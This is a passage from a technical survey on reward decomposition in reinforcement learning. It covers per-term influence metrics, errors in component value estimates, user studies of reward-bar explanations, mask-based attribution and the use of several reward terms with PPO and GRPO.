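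The other main example is a hard version of Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot must cross rough terrain with obstacles and pits. The four reward terms are forward progress and penalties for falling, effort, and head movement. In one recorded episode of a trained agent, forward progress had more influence than the fall penalty except at two moments. At the first, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. At the second, it could no longer get past an obstacle and stood still instead of risking a fall. A developer can use a plot of influence over time to find the moments worth watching on video.

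Early in training, the fall penalty dominated instead, and the predicted return from forward progress was close to zero. A robot that moves at random falls much more often than it walks, so the researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration. They tested this by starting the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raising it to 1.

Average forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps was significantly higher with this schedule than with a constant weight, in a comparison of ten runs each. Forward progress also became the dominant influence early on. The printed formula would raise the weight from 0.000004 to 0.99 within 7,000 steps, which doesn't match the description of the schedule, so the weight's exact path is uncertain. The result still agrees with Freitag and colleagues' finding that robot arms learned better when penalties came late. The result is more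 about the speed of learning than the final behavior, because the agent eventually learned a good policy without the schedule.

Changing one term's weight for part of training improved progress, which supports the diagnosis. It doesn't test the metric, because nobody checked whether the size of the improvement matched the measured influence. The paper never computes the optimal influence that the metric is meant to approximate, and no later study appears to have compared the metric with retraining. That comparison would be feasible on a task of this size. Ten seeds for the full reward and for each of the four reduced rewards would take 50 runs, and researchers could then compare the policies' actions in a fixed set of situations with the metric's predictions.

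### When the estimates are wrong

The split is exact for true values, but a neural network only estimates them. Separate components make some estimation errors obvious. Juozapaitis and colleagues noticed huge positive predictions for penalties that could never be positive. They traced these to the optimizer Adam, whose adaptive steps produced small positive values early in training. The error then grew because each update builds on earlier predictions. In a single total, positive and negative errors could have offset each other and gone unnoticed.

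MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Lunar Lander, where predictions for the crash penalty wavered around zero once the agent had learned to land. Forcing the predictions to stay at or below zero made them easier to interpret but didn't change the agent's performance.

Another check is to compare each component's prediction with the return the agent later receives. For the landing reward, the two diverged at the end of the episode. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so the critic couldn't estimate how close the reward was. The researchers added an observation that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving and trained new predictors on the same data. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation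 with the actual return rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.

Even a correct estimate can mislead a reader who treats it as a forecast. The paper warns that the components estimate returns under the learned policy, and that changing their weights in the sum doesn't show what would happen if the agent were retrained with those weights.

### Do the explanations help people?

Several experiments have tested whether people understand an agent better when they see its component values, usually as bars with one color for each term. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people with no training in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and choose what to attack at 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw reward bars, saliency maps (images that highlight the objects to which the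 agent's predictions are most sensitive), or both. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars also had a significant effect (p = 0.012), and the effect of saliency maps was marginal (p = 0.086). How well people predicted the agent's next move varied a lot between decisions, and no group improved with practice.

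Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking enemies, although it avoided attacking friendly units whenever it could. The researchers traced this to Sarsa, whose estimates included the agent's random exploratory attacks. The bars helped people spot this flaw, but a participant who trusted the bars would have misjudged what the trained agent was going to do.

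#### Guessing an agent's priorities

Other studies asked people to judge which of two rewards an agent cares about more. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested 127 people on simulated highway driving and 159 on Ms. Pac-Man. Half of the groups saw short videos, and half saw still images with reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both settings. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars ranked its priorities correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on how the moments shown were chosen, compared with 18% and 26% for people who saw no bars.

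Amitai and colleagues then combined the bars with videos that showed the car's actual path beside the path it would have taken after its second-best action. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and three in the second. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behavior only | 31% | – |
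| Videos of both paths | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bars and the videos worked significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, although 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last of the three. People in the second study always saw the combination after the other two, so practice may have helped them, but the first study didn't have this problem. Perhaps the bars and the videos make up for each other's weaknesses, since the bars show predicted rewards without the events that produce them.

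These results provide little evidence about attribution. On the highway, the correct answers followed the reward values the researchers had set, so participants were recovering something a developer already knows. In Ms. Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues established the correct answers partly from the agents' component values, which the bars display. Their agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture's update, so each bar showed what the agent could earn by pursuing one term alone. The highway agents in both papers had heads only for the three positive rewards, so participants couldn't tell from the bars whether a car had changed lanes to avoid a collision. No study asked people to predict how an agent would behave if it were retrained without a term.

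#### Linking terms to what the agent sees

A bar for the crash penalty doesn't show which car the agent might hit. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, try to add this information by learning, for each term, a mask that keeps only part of the agent's observation. Training favors masks that keep enough to predict the reward but otherwise as little as possible, and that overlap as little as possible with each other.

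Lu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games. In Gopher, the agent earns one reward for hitting a gopher and another for filling its holes, and the masks picked out the relevant objects more precisely than those from a version without these constraints. When the agent saw only what the masks kept, it still chose the same action 85% of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, it did so only 66% of the time. The rewards in that game depend on each other, because the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. They name such dependence as a limitation of the method.

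The masks in these tests came from the total reward alone, and the researchers later matched the parts they found to the game's actual rewards. "Causal" in the title refers to which parts of an observation determine rewards and actions. Hiding the gopher from a trained agent shows whether the agent uses it, but not how the agent would play if it had never been rewarded for hitting gophers.

### Algorithms without a full value function

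The influence metric needs a critic that scores individual actions. PPO normally trains a critic that scores only states, which is enough to split the advantage by reward term but not to compare actions the agent didn't take. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) uses PPO with a separate value network for each component of a robot's reward. The method computes an advantage and a policy gradient for each component, then adds the gradients. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that the critic's predictions are less closely tied to the agent's decisions when an algorithm improves the policy using observed returns.

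GRPO has no value network to split by term. If a whole response counts as one action, its component values are its scores on each term, which the training code already logs. To learn what a term does, developers have to use other methods. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), for example, used GRPO with five reward terms to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to use software tools, then retrained it with each term set to zero in turn. Removing the term for the quality of a tool call's arguments lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points but raised it on another, which the paper attributes to the model making calls more aggressively.

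A developer could still estimate component values for such a model by sampling. They would stop a response partway through, generate many completions after each of two possible next words, and average each term's score over each set. This takes a lot of computation. If about half of the completions are correct, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in the correctness term takes roughly 800 completions for each word. The estimates would also describe only the current policy, because it generates the completions and was trained on all the terms.
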